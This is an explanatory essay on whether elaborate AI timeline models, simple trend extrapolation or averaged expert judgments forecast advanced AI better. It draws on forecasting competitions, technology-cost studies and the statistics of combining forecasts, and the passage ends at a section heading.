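# Do elaborate AI timeline models beat simple extrapolation and averaging?

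## Three ways to forecast when advanced AI will arrive

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or outperforming people at every job. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and quote the median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Medians published since 2024 range from 2027 to 2116. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, and partly because they forecast different events using different methods.

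Research on forecasting in business and economics has often found that simple methods predict at least as well as complicated ones. Forecasters use both kinds of method to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, but they disagree about whether this finding applies to AI.

An elaborate model, or structural model, combines several separately estimated parts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report is a well-known example. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project describes its own later model, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human brain and how fast algorithms would improve, then combined these estimates with a forecast of available computation. Her median forecast was 2050.

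A trend extrapolation fits a line or curve to one past series and continues it. The AI Futures Project gives an example using the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. That requires 5,000-fold growth, and six years of 4.1-fold growth multiplies revenue by about 4,750. The group gives this method some weight but acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. The no-change forecast is even simpler. It predicts that the next value will equal the last one, and forecasters use it as a minimum standard.

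An aggregated judgment pools many people's estimates into one, usually by taking the mean or median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their pooled estimate was a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date for the same 50 percent chance was 2060.

In practice, forecasters mix the three methods. The AI Futures Project's model includes a trend line, and Eli Lifland, one of its authors, used his own judgment to move the model's median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. When a forecast like that turns out right, it is hard to tell which method made it accurate.

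### What the dates refer to

"AGI" (artificial general intelligence) has no single definition, so careful forecasters name a milestone instead. The survey's milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), arrives when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding tasks such as jury service where being human matters in itself. The researchers also asked about "full automation of labor", which concerns occupations instead of tasks. The median date for that was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. Automating every occupation should follow soon after HLMI, so the gap suggests that the wording of the question strongly affected the answers. The AI Futures Project notes that answers in the same survey also changed a great deal depending on whether respondents gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability.

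Other milestones concern AI research itself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is more demanding because it also needs research taste, the group's term for choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In November they all expected it in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is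 better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

Lifland's January 2030 and the survey's 2047 are not directly comparable, because they refer to different milestones and assume different conditions. HLMI would require machines that can run a restaurant kitchen, while an Automated Coder could exist without them. The two forecasts were also made almost three years apart, and the August dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

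### Effective compute and time horizon

Many forecasts measure progress toward a milestone in effective compute. "Compute" is the number of calculations that go into training a model, and effective compute multiplies it by the gain from better algorithms:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer uses four times as much computation, and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that effective compute is undefined until someone chooses a measure of capability by which two models count as equal. It also calls it increasingly doubtful that one number for training compute can determine capability at all.

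Time horizon is one such measure of capability. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for the chance of success, against human time. In symbols:

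P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. An AI with that horizon may also have a far from even chance of success on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows the code.

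*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But some doublings are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, and by November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI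 research as getting harder to measure.

### How to score a forecast

A common score for forecasts of quantities is absolute percentage error, the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome. This error is much smaller for a forecast that is too low than for one that is too high by the same factor, which matters for anything that grows exponentially. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revised a forecast made in January 2026, when the best measured 50% time horizon was about five hours. The median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours, but by March Cotra expected more than 100. If the outcome is 100 hours, the January forecast is off by 76 percent. A forecast of 100 hours against an outcome of 24 would be off by 317 percent.

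Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, recommend dividing a forecast's error by the error of a no-change forecast. In the example, a no-change forecast of five hours would have missed by 95 hours and Cotra's January forecast by 76. The ratio is 0.8, which makes Cotra's forecast look only a little better than assuming no progress. Measured in doublings, however, Cotra would have missed by 2.1 and the no-change forecast by 4.3, a ratio of about 0.5, which makes the same forecast look fairly good.

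Forecasters often use root mean squared error to score predictions of benchmark results, which run from 0 to 100 percent. They square each miss, average the squares and take the square root. Misses of 2, 2 and 10 points average 4.7 points, but their root mean squared error is 6 because squaring gives extra weight to the largest miss.

Probability forecasts need a different score. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. Halstead's model put 70 percent on AC by January 2030, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that Halstead found this too confident and lowered it to 60 percent. If AC arrives by then, the model will score better, with 0.09 to Halstead's 0.16. If it does not, Halstead will score better, with 0.36 to the model's 0.49.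 The result won't be known until AC arrives or the deadline passes, and even then one event would be weak evidence about whose method is better.

Until a forecast date arrives, forecasters can score only intermediate predictions. The AI Futures Project scores those in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that it published in April 2025. In August 2026 the project judged that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At 75 percent, AC would arrive in mid-2027.

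A good score on an intermediate prediction supports only the part of the forecast that produced it. Someone could predict time horizons perfectly and still get the AC date wrong, because it is unclear what horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does, as Lifland and colleagues concede. Intermediate predictions can also be hard to score. Cotra's prediction of 24 hours is above 16 hours, the point at which METR stops trusting its measurements. Even an estimate of about 12 hours for one model in February 2026 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

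### Why a more realistic model can predict worse

Statisticians split a forecast's expected squared error into separate sources:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

A method fitted many times, each time to a slightly different sample of the past, would produce a range of forecasts. Bias is the gap between the average of those forecasts and the true underlying value, and it comes from wrong assumptions. Variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around their average, and it comes from estimating parameters from limited data. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could have predicted. The terms add because the cross terms vanish when the total error is squared and averaged. They vanish because the scatter averages to zero by construction and future noise is independent of the data behind the forecast.

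If the true trend is accelerating, a straight-line forecast will be too low however much data goes into it. This error is called bias. Adding a parameter for curvature reduces the bias, but the forecaster then has to estimate the curvature from the same few points. Small random errors in those points change the estimate, and the effect grows the further ahead the forecast goes. This sensitivity to the data is called variance. Expected squared error, before noise, is the square of the bias plus the variance. With made-up numbers, a line with a bias of 3 and a variance of 4 has an error of 13. A curve with a bias of 1 and a variance of 16 has an error of 17, so it predicts worse even though it is closer to the truth on average. With enough data to bring its variance down to 4, the curve's error would be 5, well below the line's.

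METR faced this trade-off when it chose a curve for its time-horizon data. Growth might eventually level off, and a logistic curve in calendar time would allow for that. METR rejected the logistic partly because its early part looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The exponential avoids this variance by assuming there is no ceiling, but if there is one, the forecast will be badly biased.

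The formula fits AI timelines imperfectly, because forecasters guess many parameters instead of estimating them from data. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its values rest on data. The scatter in guesses comes from informed people guessing differently. For the parameter that sets how quickly AI's research taste improves, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists median estimates of 2.3 from Lifland, 2.69 from Halstead and 3 from Kokotajlo.

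### What "complex" means

Critics of complex forecasting object to different things. Some mean models with many parameters, and the argument about variance applies to those. A curve with ten coefficients is complex in this sense even if it isn't based on a theory.

Others mean many causal steps, as when more computation yields better AI, which speeds up research, which improves algorithms. The worry is that errors compound. If a forecast multiplies five factors and each is 20 percent too high, the product is about 2.5 times the correct value, though errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. Green and Armstrong acknowledge this danger but still count breaking a problem into parts as simplifying it, particularly when there is good information about each part.

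They can do so because they define complexity by whether the people using a forecast understand it, and explicitly exclude the number of variables from the definition. Their test is to ask users to explain the method, how the model represents prior knowledge, how its parts relate and how the forecast would help them decide. Armstrong once interviewed analysts at a large firm that had paid heavily for a model of how advertising affected its market share. None of them could explain how the model worked, even though the vendor had run courses on it.

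An AI forecast can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published a small model of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In Kokotajlo's version, uplift starts at 2, its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and AC arrives when uplift reaches 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model predicts AC in May 2028. It has three parameters and one step, and anyone can follow it. But the starting value of 2 is Kokotajlo's compromise between sources that include a METR study with estimates of 1.04 to 1.2 and a survey of Anthropic's staff with an average of 4. The group's full model has far more parameters and steps, but it comes with an interactive website and a written explanation, and a patient reader might well pass Green and Armstrong's test on it. In that case,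 evidence against incomprehensible models would not count against the full model, though being easy to follow does not reduce its variance.

The choice of simple method also matters. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations, which gave dates for SAR from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched an estimate, based on METR's work, of how much AI was already accelerating progress. The simple extrapolations spanned about a year, more than the five months between the earliest of them and the full model's date. Any comparison of elaborate and simple models has to specify what is being forecast (a median date, a probability or next year's benchmark score), over how many years, and which simple method is used.

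## The case for simple methods

The case for simple methods rests on tests in which researchers hide the last part of a data series, use several methods to predict it from the earlier part, and compare the errors. Simple methods have done so well in these tests that Green and Armstrong advise forecasters to start with a simple method and add complexity only if they need it. They put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the complexity is needed.

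A smaller group of studies ran the same kind of test on the falling costs of technologies such as solar panels. Those costs resemble AI progress more closely than monthly sales figures do.

### The 1979 study and its critics

In *Accuracy of Forecasting*, Makridakis and Hibon (1979) compared forecasting methods on 111 time series, each a run of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals. The most prestigious was the Box–Jenkins method, in which an analyst studies how each value in a series depends on earlier values and errors, picks an equation from a family called ARIMA models, estimates its parameters, and checks the remaining errors for a pattern.

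*The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that the sophisticated Box–Jenkins method was less accurate than two simple ones. Its average percentage error was 1.4 percent worse than that of a no-change forecast with a seasonal adjustment, and 2.61 percent worse than that of single exponential smoothing. Those margins are small, but many statisticians had assumed that Box–Jenkins would be clearly more accurate.

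Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* describes the objections raised when Makridakis and Hibon presented the results to the Royal Statistical Society. Maurice Priestley argued that a method's performance depends on whether the analyst has correctly identified the model that the series obeys. Chris Chatfield blamed the analysts, who were "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". Hyndman dismisses Priestley's objection because real data come from processes far messier than any model a statistician could write down. Chatfield's objection was easier to test, and Makridakis and Hibon organized a competition in which experts in each method ran it themselves.

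### How exponential smoothing works

Single exponential smoothing has one parameter, α, between 0 and 1:

next forecast = α × latest value + (1 − α) × previous forecast

Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 100 units for January and uses an α of 0.3. Sales turn out to be 110 in January, 104 in February and 120 in March. The forecasts are then:

- for February, 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 100 = 103
- for March, 0.3 × 104 + 0.7 × 103 = 103.3
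- for April, 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 103.3 = 108.3

March sales were 16.7 units above the forecast, so the method raised its next forecast by 30 percent of that gap, or 5 units. This partial adjustment keeps the shop from overreacting much if March was a fluke, while still letting the forecasts catch up over the next few months if demand has risen. With an α of 1, the next forecast would equal March sales, as in a no-change forecast.

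Exponential smoothing began as a shortcut for managing navy inventories with mechanical calculators. Statisticians later gave it a firmer basis. Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* (2006) explains that exponential smoothing methods are optimal for a class of models broader than the ARIMA family. In the simplest of these models, an underlying level drifts at random, and each measurement is that level plus some noise.

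Single smoothing assumes there is no trend, so the shop's forecast for May, June and every later month is also 108.3. This makes it a poor choice for anything that grows steadily. If a series rises by the same amount each period, forecasts with an α of 0.3 end up more than three periods' growth too low, while a no-change forecast is only one period's growth too low. Holt's version fixes this by also smoothing the trend and adding it to the forecast. A "damped" version shrinks the trend as the forecast extends further ahead. Green and Armstrong recommend damping when the trend is uncertain, but people who extrapolate AI progress usually continue the line at full slope.

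### The first three M competitions

The first competition, now known as M1, used 1,001 series from companies, industries, national economies and population statistics. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports results for 24 methods, run by experts in each field. The organizers held back the end of every series and asked for forecasts up to 6 years ahead for yearly data, 8 quarters for quarterly and 18 months for monthly. They scored the forecasts by average percentage error, mean squared error, average rank, median percentage error, and how often one method beat another. Box–Jenkins took more than an hour per series, so its expert forecast only a sample of 111, as did the experts for two other demanding methods.

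Single exponential smoothing with a seasonal adjustment had the lowest average percentage error overall. But Makridakis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between its average rank and those of the strongest complex methods across the data as a whole. Box–Jenkins, one of those complex methods, took an hour per series but did not rank significantly better.

The result also depended on the error measure. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, rescored single smoothing on the same data, dividing each error by the typical size of past changes in the series, and found that the method did poorly.

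The rankings also depended on the type of data. Single smoothing ranked slightly ahead of Holt's method and three others on monthly series, but all four beat it on yearly series, Holt's by about one place in a field of 21. The 1982 paper suggests that sophisticated methods gain nothing when the data contain a lot of randomness, as monthly and company-level figures do. AI progress is more like the yearly series because its trend is large compared with its noise, so the most relevant M1 result is that methods with a trend, including simple ones like Holt's, beat those without.

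Critics also questioned the data. *Why didn't Box-Jenkins win (again)* examined the 111 series and found many that were very short, had obvious structural changes or contained little information about their own future. If real series are like that, the paper argues, extrapolation will often fail whichever method a forecaster uses. Armstrong and Lusk's *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition* explains that the 1982 paper contained little interpretation, partly because many of its authors had a stake in particular methods and struggled to agree.

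Another complaint was that real forecasters know more than the numbers in a series. They may have heard that a machine has broken down or that a strike is coming. The second competition, M2, tested whether such knowledge helps. According to the University of Nicosia's *M2 competition*, it used only 29 series, 23 from four companies and 6 from national economies, and let forecasters add their own judgment and question the companies. Chatfield, the critic of 1979, was one of the forecasters. *The M2-competition* (1993) reports that the extra information made little or no difference to accuracy.

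M3 followed in 2000 with 3,003 series. The International Institute of Forecasters lists 645 as yearly, 756 as quarterly, 1,428 as monthly and 174 as other. The organizers set minimum lengths so that complex methods would have enough data. The University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* gives the minimums as 14 observations for yearly series, 16 for quarterly and 48 for monthly. The main score was a "symmetric" percentage error, which divides the forecast error by the average of the forecast and the outcome instead of by the outcome alone.

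The Theta method won with an average error of 13.0 percent. An automatic version of Box–Jenkins had 14.0 percent, single smoothing about 14.3 and the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast about 15.5. Theta's inventors made it sound complicated, but Hyndman and a colleague later showed that it amounts to exponential smoothing with a constant drift added, so that its forecasts rise or fall at half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data.

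ForecastPro, a commercial program that chooses between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models for each series, was close behind Theta at 13.2 percent. Its makers have not published the algorithm, but Hyndman is sure that it isn't simple. M3 therefore supports simple methods less strongly than its organizers claimed.

Green and Armstrong calculated how much lower the error of the simple methods was in each competition:

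| Competition | Series | Longest monthly forecast | Average error reduction from simple methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (1982) | 1,001 | 18 months | 34% |
| M2 (1993) | 29 | 15 months | 27% |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | 18 months | Nearly 1% |

The 34 percent figure comes from the table of methods that ran on all 1,001 series, so it leaves out Box–Jenkins. That table did include quadratic exponential smoothing, which projects any recent curvature into the future and can go badly wrong. A few very bad methods can raise the average error of a whole group, which is how simple methods could be 34 percent better than the average complex method while only tying with the best ones.

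Green and Armstrong think the advantage of simple methods had almost vanished by M3 because competitors had learned to build smoothing and damping into their entries and had stopped entering the worst complex methods. That is plausible, but it also means complex methods were improving, and they won the fourth competition in 2018.

### Green and Armstrong's review

The M competitions tested extrapolation methods almost exclusively. Green and Armstrong's 2015 review covers a wider range of methods, with 97 comparisons from 32 papers. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave enough data to calculate the difference, the complex methods' errors were 27 percent larger on average.

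They searched the internet for studies, followed references and wrote to researchers, and they say they tried especially hard to find cases where complexity helped. Of the 27 authors they could reach by email, 21 replied. They also sent drafts to mailing lists and asked for contrary evidence, and overall they looked harder for it than most reviewers do.

But they rejected most of the studies that people sent in reply, because the senders had taken "complex" to mean "having many variables". The review's test is whether users can understand a method, and this matters for AI because it changes which methods count as simple. One of the best results for simplicity comes from a model of US presidential elections that combines all 27 variables from nine earlier models and gives them equal weight. Its error was 48 percent lower than that of the typical earlier model. Someone who judged complexity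 by the number of variables would count this result in favor of complexity.

The M3 figure has a similar problem, because the methods counted as simple included Rule-Based Forecasting, an expert system that Armstrong helped develop and that uses 99 rules to weight different extrapolations. Green and Armstrong made these classifications themselves and published them so that others could disagree. They describe their estimates as crude and do not claim to have found every relevant study.

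Little of the evidence behind the overall average also concerns elaborate models of the kind used for AI timelines. Sixty-two of the 97 comparisons were between extrapolation methods. Only 23, from eight papers, involved causal models, which predict an outcome from the things that influence it. The simple method did as well or better in 19 of those. The more complex method's errors were 25 percent larger on average, but that figure comes from only five papers.

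In one of the causal studies, researchers predicted the television audience for 12 sporting events from data on 34 earlier broadcasts. A regression with one explanatory variable had 37 percent less error than two regressions with more variables. In another, exponential smoothing predicted air passenger traffic one to three years ahead with 11 percent less error than the average of ten econometric models. The air-traffic result is more impressive because the econometric models used information that smoothing ignores. But all these models were fitted to past records of what they were predicting. Nobody can fit an AI timeline model to earlier arrivals of advanced AI, so its parameters come from other data or from judgment, and it can fail for different reasons.

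Some of the review's evidence even favors breaking a problem into parts. Forecasting traffic accidents separately for urban and other roads was more accurate than forecasting the total in 76 to 85 percent of 63 comparisons, depending on the measure. Green and Armstrong count this as simplification and say it works best when different forces drive the parts. Builders of elaborate AI models would say that different forces drive computing power and algorithms.

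### Forecasting the cost of technologies

Technology costs are a closer match for AI because they can change a hundredfold over a few decades and forecasters want to predict them ten or twenty years ahead. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. They then made "hindcasts" by fitting several formulas to the data available by a past year and comparing the predictions with what happened later.

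Two of the formulas are well known. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. If that percentage is 20, three doublings reduce the cost to about 51 percent of its starting value (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Wright's law includes a possible cause of the decline, learning from experience, while Moore's law predicts cost from time alone.

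Wright's law predicted best, but Moore's law was very close behind because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by 20 percent every three years, so a forecaster who knows only the date will make the same prediction as one who knows total production. The causal variable, production, helps only when it departs from its trend. The same could happen with AI, where a model that predicts capability from computing power will agree with a plain trend in capability as long as computing power grows at a steady rate. If investment slowed, their predictions would differ, and the plain trend would miss the slowdown.

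Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such trends are likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes and continues it for τ years. There are two sources of error. The shocks of the next τ years add up to a variance of K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies this mistake by τ, so its variance is multiplied by τ². Together:

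variance of forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

For a technology with yearly shocks of about 10 percent (K = 0.1) and ten past changes to learn from, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.3 at 5 years, 1.6 at 10 years and 2.2 at 20 years. In real data, one year's shock tends to carry over into the next, so Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula, which makes the expected errors larger.

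They tested it on 53 technologies, using short windows of past data to forecast up to 20 years ahead. After they divided each error by the size that the formula predicted, the errors for very different technologies and horizons followed roughly the same distribution. An advantage of simple trends is that a forecaster can apply the same method to dozens of technologies and learn from the results how far to trust it. An elaborate model of one technology usually has no such record.

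The test somewhat favored trend extrapolation, because Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose costs had shown no significant improvement. Technologies that stalled early are also likely to be missing from data sets like these, because people keep long cost records for products that succeed. This second bias is subtler and harder to remove.

Elaborate models missed the trend in solar power costs by a wide margin. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way and colleagues (2022) gathered 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from "integrated assessment models", large models that link the economy, the energy system and the climate. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, or 23 percent over the decade, and no projection was as high as 6 percent a year. Costs actually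 fell by 15 percent a year, or about 80 percent over the decade.

A simple trend would have been too cautious as well, but by much less. Farmer and Lafond put the long-run fall in the price of solar panels at about 10 percent a year. Continuing that for ten years gives a fall of 65 percent. (Panels are only one part of a solar power system, so the comparison is rough.)

The 2,905 projections came from a much smaller number of models, which shared many assumptions, so they should not be counted as 2,905 independent failures. Some modelers had also set a minimum cost for solar power or a maximum rate at which it could spread, and these limits affected the result more than the number of equations did. This is still part of the case for simple methods, because a model with many parts has many places where a reasonable-sounding assumption can override the data. In this case, the modelers' cautious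 assumptions nearly all pushed the projections in the same direction.

### Why simple methods can win

The best-understood reason is overfitting, which adds to the variance described earlier. A flexible model overfits when it matches random features of past data. Makridakis and colleagues say in their 2020 survey that early builders of sophisticated methods wrongly assumed that the model that best fit past data would also best predict the future. Green and Armstrong describe an experiment showing that a good fit can mean little. Two economists built 50 models of each of three types from economic variables picked at random, and the models fitted the data about as well as established models in published research.

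Simple methods also tend to lose less accuracy when the process behind the data changes suddenly, which economists call a structural break. Suppose demand jumps by 100 units and stays there. A forecast from exponential smoothing with an α of 0.3 will be 70 units too low after one month, 49 after two and 34 after three. It recovers without anyone working out what happened. A model with many estimated relationships may keep applying the old ones until someone notices the change and re-estimates them.

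This second advantage is of limited use for AI timelines. Smoothing recovers from a break in the trend because it uses new data to make a new forecast every month. Someone who forecasts in 2026 that an AI milestone will arrive in 2035 can revise the date each year, but the revisions don't make the 2026 forecast any more accurate. If progress speeds up or stalls in 2029, a straight line drawn in 2026 will be wrong.

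Green and Armstrong point out that it is fairly easy to build a complex model that supports a decision someone has already made. Complexity can also make a forecast look better than it is. In one experiment, 200 people with postgraduate degrees read summaries of two research papers and gave a higher rating to the summary that included an irrelevant sentence with an equation in it.

A trend line leaves less room for this. A critic can see the data, redraw the line and check the date in a few minutes. The forecaster still has to choose which series to use, when to start it and what curve to fit. Those choices can move an AI forecast by years, but they are few and easy to see.

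Simple trends also suit AI better than slower technologies, because when something grows quickly, even a large error in its predicted level becomes a small error in the date. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a forecast that is wrong about its length by a factor of two is wrong about the date by seven months. For a technology whose cost falls by 10 percent a year, the same error shifts the date by more than six years. This only helps a forecaster who knows what level corresponds to the milestone, and nobody knows that level for the Automated Coder.

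### How far ahead a trend can go

Even people who favor extrapolating trends agree that a trend shouldn't be extended forever. In 2026 Kokotajlo gave a rule of thumb that a trend can be extended about as far forward as it reaches back. METR's time-horizon data begin in 2019, so a forecaster using this rule in 2026 could extend the trend to about 2033. A forecaster who thinks the pace of progress changed in 2024, and so uses only the data since then, could extend it only to about 2028.

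Farmer and Lafond's formula provides a rough justification for the rule. The two sources of error are the same size when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back (τ = m). Over shorter horizons, most of the error comes from future shocks, which no forecaster could avoid. As the horizon lengthens, the share that comes from misjudging the slope gradually grows, reaching two thirds of the variance at τ = 2m.

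The formula is based on the assumption that the trend will continue, but a different argument allows for it to end. If we are equally likely to be observing a trend at any point in its life, there is a 50 percent chance that we are in the first half and that the trend will last at least as long again. On this reasoning, a trend extended to the limit of Kokotajlo's rule has only about a 50 percent chance of still holding at that point. The argument doesn't take into account anything we know about the particular trend, including how much money and electricity it would take to sustain it.

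Kokotajlo's own August 2026 median for the Automated Coder, November 2027, falls within even the rule's shorter window. The rule allows Lifland's median of January 2030 only if the trend since 2019 still holds. The surveyed researchers' date for machines that outperform people at every task, 2047, is 21 years away, so extrapolating to it would require a steady trend going back to about 2005. The time-horizon series covers only a third of that period.

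## The case for averaging

A forecaster who cannot tell which trend line, model or expert to trust can average several of them. The statistician Francis Galton found a famous example in 1906 at a competition to guess the weight of an ox. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues recount in *Forecast combinations* (2022) that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the true weight, and that the middle guess was within nine pounds of it. In the first M competition, a formal test of forecasting methods, the plain average of several methods was also more accurate than the individual methods.

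### Why an average beats most of its members

When some forecasts are too high and others too low, averaging cancels part of the error. Suppose three people predict that a technology will arrive in 2029, 2033 and 2040, and it arrives in 2035. They miss by 6, 2 and 5 years, while their average, 2034, misses by one. If the technology arrives in 2045 instead, all three predictions are too early, so their errors don't cancel. The average then misses by 11 years, which is better than two of the predictions but worse than the prediction of 2040.

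A simple identity covers both cases:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

If arrival is in 2035, the members' squared errors are 36, 4 and 25, which average 21.7. Their squared distances from the average forecast, 2034, are 25, 1 and 36, which average 20.7. The difference is 1, the squared error of the average forecast. Squared distances cannot be negative, so the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the mean of its members' squared errors, and its advantage grows as the members disagree more. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) extends this result to a large family of scores for probability forecasts, including the Brier score.

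The guarantee only compares the average with a typical member, so the best member may still do better. Averaging is attractive when nobody can tell in advance which member is best.

### Forecasters who read the same papers

How much averaging helps depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. Suppose n forecasts are unbiased, each has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is n variances of σ² plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

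variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The same quantity can be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. The second term shrinks toward zero as more forecasters join, but the first stays where it is. If ρ is positive, the variance therefore cannot fall below ρσ², however large the crowd. For forecasters who are each typically wrong by 10 years, the typical error of their average (its standard deviation) is:

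| Number of forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 8.9 |

A thousand forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are no more accurate than two independent ones.

Nobody can measure ρ for AI timelines, because there are no past arrivals of advanced AI to check, but forecasters' revisions suggest that it is high. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that all five had shortened their estimates in recent years. If their errors were unrelated, some groups would probably have moved the other way. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people reconsidering their timelines in November 2026 in response to a single METR report. Lifland and colleagues were among them, and named that report as the biggest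 single influence on their new dates. If the report is wrong, all these forecasts got worse together, and averaging them won't help.

Deferring to other experts has a similar effect. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested to Kokotajlo that coding uplift minus 1 was doubling about every three and a half months. But Lifland and colleagues report that he used five months, partly out of respect for other researchers, including Lifland, who thought the doubling time was longer. This may well have improved Kokotajlo's own forecast, but it made averaging it with Lifland's less useful, because Lifland's opinion now counts in both.

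The formula assumes that the forecasts are unbiased. If all the forecasters share a bias b, the expected squared error of their average rises by b², and adding forecasters does not reduce that increase. With a correlation of 0.5, a typical individual scatter of 10 years and a shared bias of 5 years, the root mean squared error is 8.9 years for ten forecasters and 8.7 for a thousand.

Recent forecasts have shared biases. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts had the same problem. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that by November AI was making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. Less than three months earlier, even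 the most aggressive of their three model-based forecasts had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large. An average of probabilities cannot be higher than the highest of them, so averaging the three forecasts would also have given less than 4 percent. METR's figure is uncertain, and anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace would be unsurprising for progress at Anthropic as a whole. But if the figure is roughly right, no weighting of the three forecasts would have fixed the mistake.

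### The forecast combination puzzle

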